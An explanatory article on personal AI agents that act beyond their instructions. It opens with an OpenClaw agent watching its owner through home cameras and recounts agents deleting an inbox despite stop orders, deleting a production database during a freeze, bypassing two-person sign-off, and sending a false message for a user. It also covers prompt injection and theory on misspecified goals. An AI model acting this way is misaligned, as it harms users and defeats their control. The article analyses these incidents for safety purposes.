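# Personal AI agents that act beyond their instructions: open-ended goals, monitoring and safeguards

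## A request to stay hydrated, and how personal agents work

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person across their accounts, devices and data, and does some of this work without waiting for a prompt. A chatbot can suggest a flight, but a personal agent can also book it, add it to the calendar and message the user when the departure time changes. The user can also give the agent an open-ended goal, which is an instruction that names an outcome without limiting the means. The agent then chooses the means, and some of its choices may surprise the user because they involve reading private data or watching what the user does.

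Nat Friedman, an investor who used to run the code-hosting company GitHub, described such a case at Stripe Sessions 2026, the payment company's conference (Stripe's transcript, *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*). In January 2026 he had installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and linked it to much of what he owned. He connected it to the cameras in his house "so I could see them" and gave it his blood tests and DNA data. The agent soon concluded that he was dehydrated and urged him to drink more water. Friedman told it to do whatever it takes to make sure he did.

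On 29 January the agent messaged Friedman that it could see him on the camera. It told him to walk to the kitchen right now and drink a bottle of water, and said it would watch to make sure he did. He went and drank. The agent then sent him a camera frame of him drinking, with the words "Good job."

Friedman said he had also told the agent to break laws if it had to. He said this right after one of his hosts joked that he had built the paperclip maximizer. In that well-known thought experiment, an imaginary AI turns everything into paperclips because its goal has no stopping point. The transcript doesn't show whether Friedman had typed those words to the agent in January or was playing along with the joke.

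In his second story, from a couple of days later, he was riding home from work in a Tesla that was driving itself and exchanging voice messages with the agent about sleep. The agent recommended a supplement, magnesium bisglycinate, and he replied that he had none. The car turned, and the agent told him it had redirected the navigation to a Whole Foods on the way. He went in and bought the supplement. By his account, he gave no sweeping order this time and only mentioned that he didn't have any.

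Friedman told both stories with evident pleasure, but when his hosts asked how such a product could reach ordinary consumers, he said that it is not safe right now. He was concerned about prompt injection, much more than the cameras. In prompt injection, an outsider plants text in an email or a web page and the model follows it as if the user had written it, so he keeps his own agent away from any inbox that strangers can write to. He also said that everyone he knows runs coding agents with the permission prompts switched off, though he had no figures. In both of his stories, the agent was pursuing its owner's interests as it had inferred them, and no attacker was involved.

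This account rests on Friedman's recollection, which he shared with an audience about three months after the event. He was then working at Meta, which was preparing its own personal agent. He showed no log on stage, so the exact wording of his instruction, the agent's settings and the number of times it looked through the cameras remain unknown. Retellings add no log either, and some omit that Friedman gave the agent access to the cameras himself. Barrish's blog post has the agent watching through "a connected camera" without saying who connected it. Blockchain.News' *OpenClaw Agent Enforces Hydration Habit* (2026) does the same and reduces the exchange to a single instruction. A reader of either could suppose that the agent had gained access on its own. Friedman's account does not include any request to watch him through the cameras. Whether he had nonetheless authorized that use, and whether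 it intruded on him, are separate questions from what happened.

### From a message to an action

Nothing in the story requires unusual technology. OpenClaw is free software that runs on the user's own machine, often a small computer that stays on day and night. It passes requests to a separate AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude, and lets that model run commands and change files, as Scientific American's *OpenClaw* explained. The developer Peter Steinberger created it, and it was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot before it became OpenClaw. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and widely read blogger, dated the first code to 25 November 2025 and reported that by 15 February the project had 196,000 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like.

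The system runs in a loop. When a message comes in, for instance over WhatsApp, the software sends the model its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier sessions and the conversation so far. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, the model then returns either a text reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular tool with particular parameters. If it returns a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a text reply, which the software delivers and saves. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* gives a default limit of 48 hours for each attempt by a model.

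The model therefore never accesses a camera or a file directly. Its actions all pass through the software around it, where checks can be added.

Friedman did not describe how the kitchen episode worked technically, but a system of this design would need only a few rounds of the loop. The model would request a frame from a camera and send Friedman a message. It would then request more frames until one showed him with the bottle, and send him that frame with a last message. Each step by itself would be an ordinary tool call, like looking up the weather.

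What the loop can do depends on what the user has connected to it. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, describe a central program, the gateway, that connects the messaging channels and routes incoming messages. Devices can also join the gateway, and each one declares what it can do. A layer of tools covers files, the web browser, messaging and automation, and users can add "skills", packages of instructions and code that let the agent do new kinds of tasks. Jin and colleagues treat the tool layer as the point where a mistake in the model's reasoning becomes a real action.

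An agent that can run commands can also install tools beyond those it started with. When the *Scientific American* reporter forwarded some voice memos for transcription, his agent downloaded and installed transcription software and saved the text to his desktop. He then asked it to set up whatever it needed to telephone him, and it called him as he was finishing the article. Agents also take small steps that nobody requested. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, the writer plugged in a new drive and told OpenClaw that it was ready. The agent mounted the drive and, without being asked, configured the computer to mount it at every start.

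### Memory, and what drops out of it

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the software has to supply its memory. OpenClaw does this with plain text files, which the user can open and read. According to its documentation, one file holds the user's preferences, relationships and current projects, another holds lasting facts and decisions, and dated notes record what happened each day. The model remembers only what is in such files. If an agent writes a conclusion into one of them, such as "he is dehydrated", later sessions start from that conclusion, whether or not it is correct. Jin and colleagues observe more generally that sensitive information and errors can persist after the conversation that produced them and continue to shape behaviour.

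Within a conversation, an agent's working memory is limited to the context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can process at once. An agent that runs for days fills this window, and the software then performs context compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary and keeps the recent messages word for word. OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes this as on and silent by default. The full history stays on disk, but on its next turn the model receives only the summary and the recent messages.

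Suppose Friedman had told his agent early on to leave the bedroom camera alone. After compaction, that limit would still be in the model's context only if the summary included it or the agent had saved it in a memory file. A summary could well keep the goal, which comes up in every exchange about water, and drop a prohibition that came up once. This is an inference from OpenClaw's design, since its documentation does not discuss lost instructions. The documentation describes a default rule that preserves opaque identifiers through compaction, but no such rule for a user's prohibitions. OpenClaw partly addresses the problem by giving the agent an extra turn just before compaction to write lasting notes to disk. A limit saved there is more likely to survive because the notes are outside the conversation that compaction shortens.

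### Acting without a prompt

A chatbot responds only when somebody sends it a message. OpenClaw also has a scheduled wake-up, the "heartbeat", which starts a turn of the loop without a message from the user. OpenClaw's documentation gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of login. By default the heartbeat runs in the main conversation, so the model's input includes the earlier exchanges and any goal the user set in them. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the software discards. Otherwise the agent can act or write to the user. Nous Research describes a similar function for its Hermes agent in *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, where the example is an instruction to check a piece of software every ten minutes and report any meaningful change.

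What the agent does when it wakes depends heavily on a few lines of text. The default prompt printed in OpenClaw's documentation tells the model to read a checklist file if one exists, follow it strictly and not revive old tasks from earlier chats. The same page also says that the default prompt nudges the agent to check up on "your human" occasionally during the day, but the printed prompt contains no such line. That line would make a considerable difference, because the agent would look in on a person rather than just work through a list. The user can also ask the agent to edit the checklist, and one added line about water would turn a single request into a check every half-hour.

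Friedman gives no indication of what triggered the message of 29 January. A heartbeat could have triggered it, since a copy of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) from 16 January lists wake-ups every 30 minutes and delivery to the user's most recent contact as defaults. An unprompted message would therefore have needed no special setup. But Friedman may equally have written to the agent shortly before, or the agent may have been running some other scheduled task.

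The last component is the set of permissions. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, in version 2026.6.9, lists five modes for commands that the agent wants to run on a computer:

| Mode | What happens to a command |
|---|---|
| Deny | The software blocks it. |
| Allowlist | The software runs it only if it is on a list of permitted commands. |
| Ask | The software runs listed commands and asks the user about the rest. |
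| Auto | The software runs listed commands and sends the rest to an automated reviewer, then to a person if the reviewer does not approve. |
| Full | The software runs it without asking. |

If a command needs approval and no approval screen is available, it is refused by default. In auto mode, according to OpenClaw's *Safer than YOLO*, the reviewer may allow only one low-risk command at a time and must treat the command's text as untrusted, in case it contains instructions aimed at the reviewer. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends auto mode for coding agents that need useful access to a machine.

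The default has not always matched the recommended mode. A copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* from May 2026 states that commands run without any approval by default. Version 2026.6.9 no longer contains that sentence. It is unclear which default applied in January, when Friedman set up his agent, or whether he changed it.

These settings sort actions by command, regardless of purpose. If a program that fetches a camera frame is on the permitted list, the software runs it whether the user is checking for a parcel or the agent is checking that the user is drinking water. The settings' advantage over an instruction in the chat is that the software enforces them, whereas the instruction works only if the model follows it. Willison (2026) reproduced a 23 February post by a user who had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete an inbox in bulk. The user could not stop it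 by sending messages from a phone and had to run to the computer.

### Who offers personal agents

Friedman thought developers could build such a product either by starting with something safe and slowly adding capabilities, or by starting with something that can do anything and slowly adding safety. OpenClaw took the second approach, and he thought the market had largely chosen it too. Large companies have since released agents for people who would never edit a configuration file.

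Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026 for people aged 18 and over, as ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reported. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. According to Meta's own description in *Introducing Muse* (2026), a second agent called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, Muse checks with the user before sending an email or making a purchase, and the user can inspect a complete record of what it has done and plans to do. Users also choose which services to connect and how much access each one gives. InfoCity's *Meta выпустила ИИ-агента Muse для повседневных задач* (2026) lists health, fitness and smart-home services among them. Muse therefore comes with much of what Friedman had to set up himself.

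OpenAI has an agent called Dot. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 12 October 2026) compares it with Meta's agent, Muse, and finds that both can access a user's emails, logins and calendar events. OpenAI has also hired Steinberger, according to Friedman's hosts at the Stripe conference. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse AI* lists Google and Microsoft among the companies competing to offer an agent that people will trust to act for them.

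Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, says in Asianet Newsable's *META Launches Personal AI Assistant Designed To Handle Everyday Tasks* that Muse checks in before anything "sensitive or important" and needs confirmation for purchases. He says it works on its own when it helps to organize the day, suggests fitness ideas or plans meals. Advice to drink more water would belong with the tasks it does on its own.

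## What counts as acting beyond instructions

The fact that Friedman never asked his agent to watch him does not by itself make the watching a breach, because people leave most of what they want unsaid. Someone who asks for a table at eight also wants the agent to find the restaurant's booking page and enter a name, and would be annoyed if asked to approve each step. A definition of acting beyond instructions must exclude such steps but include those the user would have refused.

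Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, offer a definition precise enough for a computer to check. They wrote it for coding agents, which write and run programs on a developer's machine. An action is "overeager" when

$$op \notin A \;\land\; \left(\Delta\Sigma^{write}_{op} \neq \emptyset \;\lor\; \Delta\Sigma^{read}_{op} \cap R_{sensitive} \neq \emptyset\right)$$

Under this definition, an action is overeager if the user's prompt doesn't authorize it and it either changes something or reads from a sensitive place. Here $op$ is a single action, such as one command, and $A$ is the set of actions that the prompt authorizes, "explicitly or implicitly". $\Sigma$ is the state of the environment, including its files, running programs and network connections. $\Delta\Sigma^{write}_{op}$ is the part of that state the action changes, and $\Delta\Sigma^{read}_{op}$ is the part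 it reads. $R_{sensitive}$ is a predefined list of places with sensitive contents, such as the folder that holds a developer's login keys. The symbol $\emptyset$ means "nothing".

Overreach means the same thing for a personal agent, but it covers more. The agent can change calendars and bank balances and send messages, and a list of sensitive places would have to include cameras and health records.

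Qu and colleagues illustrate the definition with a user who casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to a project, and the fifth looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of the login credentials for a live system. The request authorizes deleting the rubbish but not the credentials, so an agent that deletes the credentials has overreached, even though the folder ends up tidy. Listing the file names cannot count as overreach, because it changes nothing and reads nothing sensitive. An agent that plans to delete the credentials and then stops has not overreached either, because the definition covers only what the agent did.

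Under this definition, an agent can act beyond its instructions even if the action succeeds and does no harm. For example, the agent that set its owner's computer to mount a new drive at every start overreached slightly if his remark that the drive was ready did not cover that change.

The list of sensitive sources is harder to apply to private life than to a developer's machine, where it is short and fairly conventional. At home, a supermarket order and a calendar entry might each look harmless but together reveal a pregnancy, and the definition would not cover this if neither source was on the list.

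### Who decides what is authorized

$A$ is the main difficulty, because users rarely write it down. Qu and colleagues defined it themselves by marking the boundary of each test scenario in advance, then used a fixed set of rules to compare the agent's recorded actions with that boundary. They acknowledge that this works only where someone can list the boundaries before the run. The agents they tested overstepped more often when the prompt left the boundaries unstated, as prompts normally do.

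If $A$ is defined by the literal wording of a request, most requests authorize too little, because users don't mention steps such as using the booking page, while "do whatever it takes" authorizes almost anything. Another option is to define $A$ by the settings, so that the agent may do whatever the user has switched on. Software can check this easily, but an agent that stays within its permissions then never counts as overreaching, even if the user had no idea what a permission covered.

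*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a "boundary violation" as an agent going beyond "what the user understood they had delegated". The paper sorts 695 publicly documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure, of which this is one. The category includes incidents in which users could not tell what the agent could access, because the agent still went further than they thought they had allowed.

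However, a user's understanding of a permission is hard to verify, because nobody else can observe it and a user who regrets the result may sincerely remember agreeing to less. A workable compromise is to treat a permission as authorizing only what the user could reasonably have understood from it at the time. Other people can then examine the wording of the permission screen as evidence.

It may be impossible to tell from an agent's action alone whether it went beyond its instructions. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected it. The agent then published a post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. Wang and colleagues classify this as a boundary violation because the task was to contribute code. Willison (2026) thought it looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do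 on its own, but noted that an owner could easily prompt a bot to do it. If the owner did, the agent was following instructions and the owner was responsible for the attack.

### How agents get outside their scope

The formula classifies actions by their effects, but anyone who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know the cause. An agent working on its user's own task can overreach by four routes:

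- **Misjudged scope:** the agent takes a request to cover more than the user intended.
- **Lost instruction:** the agent no longer has a limit that the user gave it earlier.
- **Excess permission:** the settings allow more than the user realized, and the agent makes use of it.
- **Crossed limit:** the agent recognizes a limit and crosses it to reach the goal.

A malfunction is different because the agent attempts something authorized but does it badly. Wang and colleagues cite the coding agent of the company Lovable, which wrote a login check that admitted the people it should have kept out. More than 170 apps were released with the error. This was a malfunction because writing a login check was a legitimate part of the agent's work.

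Prompt injection is a separate problem because the instruction comes from someone with no authority to give it. Krebs on Security (2026) describes agents as blurring the line between data, which a program reads, and code, which it runs.

The formula alone does not separate these cases from the four routes. A mistyped path that wipes the wrong folder would satisfy it, and so would a planted instruction that empties an account. Qu and colleagues separate them mainly through their test design, which uses ordinary requests that an agent can complete without overstepping. However, one of their scenario families is named "prompt_injection_compliance".

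In a simple example of misjudged scope, a journalist asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. It bought a dozen through Instacart and charged about $31 to his card. A better instruction, such as "list the prices and don't buy anything", would probably have prevented the purchase. The columnist in Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* gave a similar instruction when she asked OpenAI's agent to help cancel some subscriptions, telling it that she wanted to press the unsubscribe button herself. The agent opened the right pages, messaged her and waited. But this was only one trial, on a short task where the agent was unlikely to lose track of the instruction.

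Other cases involve more than one route. Annica Benning, whose story appears in Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement*, had returned a swimsuit and asked her agent, made by the startup Instinct, to suggest alternatives from the same site. It sent her a link to approve its selection. She says she never approved it, but she got an email confirming that she had bought a bikini. According to her, the approval link applies to credit cards, and the agent had paid with store credit. The agent seems to have taken a request for suggestions as a request to buy, and a gap in the approval rule let the purchase through. It may also have recognized that it needed her consent and gone ahead anyway, but confirming that would require the agent's log. Telling the agent not to buy anything might have helped, though Benning had good reason to think the approval link made that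 unnecessary.

Shane Mac, a startup chief executive in the same article, ran two agents from SpaceXAI. One could read his bank accounts and the other was linked to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. The banking agent posted a snapshot of his balances and household bills to a team chat. Mac said it had confused chat groups with similar names and "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". If he wanted the figures sent to a different group, the agent malfunctioned while doing an authorized job. But Mac also believed he had kept his personal and work accounts separate, and a banking agent with no connection to the company's Slack could not have made this mistake, even with an ambiguous instruction.

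### An order that dropped out of memory

The post that Willison reproduced describes how OpenClaw bulk-deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. The workflow had gone well for weeks on a small test inbox before she tried it on her real one. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

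The agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Screenshots described in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* show Yue repeatedly telling it to stop as it continued. It stopped only when she killed its processes on the host computer.

Yue attributes this to context compaction. She says her real inbox was large enough to trigger it, and the resulting summary left out her order to wait. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* accepts this explanation and adds that she gave the order while the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts, a task the summary may have kept.

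The agent's later admission is weak evidence for either account. When Yue reminded it of her order after the deletions and asked whether it remembered, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Read literally, this would make the case a crossed limit. But Yue's question had just restated the order, so the model could have given that answer whether or not the order was in its context when it deleted the emails.

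It is harder to explain why the agent continued after Yue sent messages telling it to stop. They were only moments old, so compaction is unlikely to have removed them. The software may not have passed them to the model until the current run had finished, or the model may have received them and continued. According to *Tom's Hardware*, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in command for a plain "stop", and she had phrased her orders differently.

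Yue also said that before the incident she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files. She thought she might have missed one but had not worked that out. A leftover instruction could have encouraged the agent to act without waiting, which would point towards misjudged scope.

The deletion most likely began because an instruction was lost, and the failure to stop it was a separate problem. Better wording would not have prevented the deletion, since the instruction was already clear and no wording helps once a summary leaves the instruction out. Saving it in the memory file might have helped, and the agent did so afterwards.

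### A permission that covered more than the user thought

In late September 2026, Toronto content creator Matt Robb let Muse, Meta's AI agent, sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a buyer turned up outside his house late at night. *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, recounts that Muse had agreed to a deal and given out Robb's home address without his knowledge. When the buyer arrived, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, also without his knowledge.

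Robb first said the agent had acted without permission. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that he revised his account after David Singleton, a Meta executive, got involved. Muse had drafted a message template that included the pickup address. Robb had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time", and Muse sent the message to everyone who made an offer. He had expected it to check with him first. The *Los Angeles Times* agrees on what he selected and what he expected, but reports that the address came from his Marketplace profile and that he granted the permission when he first let Muse use it.

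Whether this was overreach depends on who sets $A$. Muse did what Robb's settings allowed, but it went well beyond what he understood he was allowing. Under the compromise suggested above, the answer depends on what he could see when he chose "allow always". If the screen showed the message with his address in it, he could have inferred that the address would go to a buyer. It is less clear that he could have inferred that every bidder would get it, or that Muse would also accept an offer on his behalf. On either version of events, the route is excess permission.

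It might have helped if Robb had told Muse to ask before it gave out his address or agreed to a sale. But he had set a minimum price for a second item, and Muse still seemingly suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less. This is a clearer overreach than disclosing the address, because Robb had stated the limit outright. Meta acknowledged the error but did not elaborate. Muse may have lost the minimum price, misread it or ignored it to close the sale, but no public information shows which.

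The message "Yep, I'm here!" was also untrue. Permission to reply to buyers may cover sending a message, but Robb is very unlikely to have thought it covered false statements about where he was.

### Limits that the agent may have recognized

Showing that an agent knowingly crossed a limit requires evidence that the limit was in its context when it acted and that it treated the limit as applying. Public reports seldom contain this evidence. Wang and colleagues based their 12 kinds of failure on what they could observe in the reports and did not infer intentions, so none of the 12 depends on whether the agent knew it was crossing a limit.

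The closest case in their collection is from July 2025. A company founder had explicitly told the coding agent of Replit, a programming platform, that code and actions were frozen, and had repeatedly told it not to make any changes. The agent ran destructive commands and deleted the production database, which held the live service's records. Qu and colleagues put the loss at more than 1,200 records. The agent then reported that it had deleted the database "without permission during an active code and action freeze".

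Like the reply to Yue, this statement was made after the event, so it does not prove what the model was taking into account before it acted. The repeated orders make a lost instruction less likely but do not rule it out. Unclear wording was hardly the problem, since the founder had already said plainly what he wanted. An agent without write access to the production database could not have deleted it, however it interpreted the freeze.

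Amazon's Kiro agent is harder to classify. While assigned to fix a bug, it inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off required for changes to live systems. An Amazon cloud service in mainland China was offline for about thirteen hours. Wang and colleagues treat this as authority that had spread beyond its original purpose. That is right if the inherited access let Kiro proceed without ever encountering the sign-off rule. If Kiro encountered the rule and used the access to get around it, it also crossed a limit. In either case, more careful instructions about the bug would not have removed the access.

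### Five hundred messages

Chris Boyd's case may not have involved any of the four routes. Boyd, a software engineer, set up OpenClaw in late January 2026, and it sent him a news digest every morning. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that he then gave it access to iMessage. By his account, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts.

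Boyd called the software "half-baked" and "glued together haphazardly", which suggests a malfunction, perhaps a step that kept repeating. But the technical cause is unclear, and the agent may instead have misjudged the scope of its task by treating its new access as a reason to contact people. Either way, the permission was too broad for the job Bloomberg Law describes, because a news digest for one person does not require access to everyone in his address book.

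Boyd's case is also awkward for the formal definition, which assesses actions one at a time. A single message to Boyd might have been acceptable, and the 500th could have had the same wording. The 500th counts as overreach only if $A$ includes an unstated limit on how many messages the agent may send. Most people would say it does, but a benchmark designer would have to write that limit down.

An instruction to message only Boyd could have prevented a misjudgement, but it would not have stopped a faulty loop. A connection that could send only to Boyd would have protected his wife and his contacts in either case. To protect Boyd too, it would also have needed to cap the number of messages.

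### Whether the user is at fault

Yue, Robb and Boyd had all connected the accounts that their agents later misused, and many people blame users for that. Commenters criticized Yue for making such a basic mistake in her position. She agreed that it was a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident. Meta says that each person who uses Muse stays in control and decides how much access it gets. In the Associated Press report, Veronica Rivera, who teaches cybersecurity and privacy at Georgia Tech, compares using an agent to handing someone your keys and a to-do list. The risk depends on what access the user gives the agent.

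There is a good argument for this view. If an agent could never rely on a user's grant of access, it would have to ask about everything. Robb could also have granted narrower access. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time.

Jason Aten, a technology columnist at *Inc.*, makes the opposing case. He reported that Muse's Mac app had read his text messages although he thought he had explicitly denied it access. Meta replied that the feature is opt-in, and its spokesperson Andy Stone said that a user has to turn on both Apple's "Full Disk Access" setting and a Messages connector in Muse. Aten is certain he did not grant the permission. But he argues that even if he had clicked something without realizing it, that would still be "really bad", because designers should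 not build systems that surprise people in this way.

That argument holds whichever of them is right about the clicks, but a user's surprise shows that a design is faulty only if the user took reasonable care. The people in these cases were better prepared than most. Yue works on AI safety, Boyd writes software, and Robb and Aten cover technology for a living. If they misjudged what their agents would do, ordinary customers are likely to do so too. The sample is skewed, however, because mishaps become news when they happen to people with an audience, and nobody has counted the users who chose "allow always" and got what they expected.

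A more useful test is whether a careful person could have foreseen the result from what the product displayed. Yue had little chance of foreseeing it, because she gave a clear order in the place where users normally give orders, and OpenClaw compacts conversations silently by default. She could have learned about the memory file from the documentation, but she may have had no warning at the time that the order was gone. Robb had a better chance, since he selected the broader of two labelled options.

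Even so, his click is weaker evidence of consent than it looks. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action can start approving requests reflexively, which Meta gave as a reason to ask less often. If Meta expects some approvals to be reflexive, it cannot treat each one as a considered decision, especially one that lasts indefinitely and covers a home address.

Apple has also treated this as a design problem. On 2 October 2026 it said it would add new controls to its Mac operating system because agents were getting broad access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding". It named no product. Apple competes with some of the companies whose agents run on its computers, so it is not a neutral party.

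Wang and colleagues found that what users can see, stop and undo depends heavily on the agent's configuration, not just on the underlying model. OpenClaw users do much of that configuration themselves. Yue and Boyd chose free, experimental software and set it up themselves, which strengthens the case for holding them partly responsible. Robb used a finished product that Meta advertises as safe, private and built for everyone. Meta designed the permission screen and decided what "allow always" would cover, so Meta bears more of the responsibility for his surprise.

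## What "do whatever it takes" leaves out, and why it leads to watching

Yue's and Robb's agents exceeded the limits they had been given, whereas Friedman's instruction contained none. In Stripe's transcript, he recalls telling the agent to do "whatever it takes to make sure I drink water". Read literally, this instruction specifies one result and allows any means of achieving it.

Writing the instruction as a score makes the omission visible. Let $a$ stand for a plan the agent could follow. The literal instruction ranks plans by

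$$U(a) = P(\text{he drinks} \mid a)$$

which is the probability that he drinks if the agent follows plan $a$. A score closer to what most people would want also subtracts what the plan costs them:

$$U^{*}(a) = P(\text{he drinks} \mid a) - \sum_i w_i\, c_i(a)$$

Here $c_i(a)$ measures one kind of harm, such as lost privacy, broken sleep or an embarrassed guest, and $w_i$ is how much the user minds it. The literal instruction sets every $w_i$ to zero. Friedman presumably never decided that his privacy didn't matter, but not mentioning it has the same effect on how plans are ranked.

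### An old worry about literal orders

Norbert Wiener made this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), before any machine could have acted on such an order. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), drew it from stories about magic that carries out orders literally. In one, the sorcerer's apprentice makes a broom carry water for him, cannot stop it, and has nearly drowned by the time his master returns. In another, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener added an industrial example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

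Wiener's warning applies only to machines that people cannot effectively interfere with once they have started them, because the action is too fast and irrevocable. He wrote that we had better be sure such a machine's purpose is the one we really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Yue was close to that situation when her emails were disappearing before she could reach the computer, but Friedman, who was asked to walk to the kitchen, had plenty of time to refuse.

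But Wiener also thought that an off switch is useless to someone who lacks the information to use it. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he receives no signals about where his limbs are. Friedman knew about the camera because the agent told him. If the agent had checked it silently, he could still have switched the agent off, but he would have had no reason to.

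The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem its modern name, "perverse instantiation", which means that a system satisfies its stated goal in a way its designers did not foresee and would reject. In his best-known example, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. According to an article on Bostrom's book by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he held that forbidding interference with facial muscles would not solve the problem. Such a ban rules out one bad method but leaves the others that nobody thought of.

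*Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, argues that a machine clever enough to do this would know what its designers meant, but its goal would still be to produce smiles, not to do what they meant. This argument assumes the kind of machine Bostrom (2014) described in *Superintelligence*, a "utility-maximizing agent" whose programmer has to write down its final goal. How well it applies to personal agents depends largely on whether they are machines of that kind.

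Amodei, Olah and colleagues made the same point in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) without assuming superintelligence. In their example, a robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its way. Its designer can add a penalty for the vase, but the room also contains electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything worth protecting. They wrote that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest, so an agent optimizing it might cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. They also expected side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them, and a disturbance is more likely to make them worse than better.

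### When leaving something out is guaranteed to hurt

Leaving something out of an objective is often harmless, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when it must do harm in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

In this model, a human cares about $L$ attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy objective that mentions only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. The human's utility $U$ and the constraint function $C$ are both continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. Only states $s$ with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, so the robot eventually has to give up some of one attribute to get more of another. Each attribute $i$ cannot fall below a floor $b_i$. The robot changes the world step by step until the proxy reaches or approaches its highest possible value.

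Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one and score higher, so the process would not yet have settled.

A floor might still be tolerable. The second theorem therefore asks when the human is sure to end up badly off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization "$u$-costly" if $\liminf_{t\to\infty} U(s^{(t)}) \le u$, which means that however long the robot runs, true utility keeps coming back to $u$ or lower, or at least arbitrarily close to it. If the proxy converges on its highest value, true utility has to end at or below $u$ as well. The theorem is that the set

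$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

is compact for every $u$ if and only if the following holds: for every $u$, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than $L$ attributes, and every unmentioned attribute $k$, there is a number $B$ such that optimization is $u$-costly whenever $b_k < B$.

"Compact" means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. The condition $b_k < B$ means that at least one neglected attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage. When both conditions hold, no choice of proxy attributes or optimization method avoids the loss.

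Their example is a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designer's utility is the sum of these four values, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose each value starts at 5, which gives the highest possible utility of 20, and none can fall below zero. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement will raise both to about 7.1 and reduce the other two to zero. The sum it maximizes rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the designer's utility falls from 20 to about 14.1.

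Hydration fits this model only in part. The theorem describes what happens in the limit, so it doesn't settle whether the first glass of water is a good result. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own run of the recommendation example, which starts with high diversity and well-being but leaves room for improvement, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. By Friedman's account, his agent never got past the first, pleasant stage. The model also assumes that giving up more of a neglected attribute always advances the goal a little further. That may not hold at home, where the thirtieth camera frame of the day probably doesn't make anyone more likely to drink. And the worst possible loss of privacy in one kitchen may be bad, but not bad enough to meet the condition on floors. The theorem applies better to an agent that keeps such a goal for months, with access to more and more accounts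 and devices, than to Friedman's agent on the morning it sent one message.

### Four ways to get someone to drink

An example with made-up numbers shows how considering intrusiveness can change an agent's choice. The agent has four ways to reach its goal, each with a chance of success and an intrusiveness score on an arbitrary scale.

| Means | Chance that he drinks | Intrusion cost | Chance minus 0.05 per unit of cost |
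|---|---|---|---|
| Send a reminder | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Ask him to report back | 0.75 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Use a bottle with a sensor | 0.85 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Watch through the camera | 0.95 | 8 | 0.55 |

An agent that maximizes the chance of success picks the camera. If it subtracts 0.05 for each unit of intrusion, it picks the bottle and ranks the camera last.

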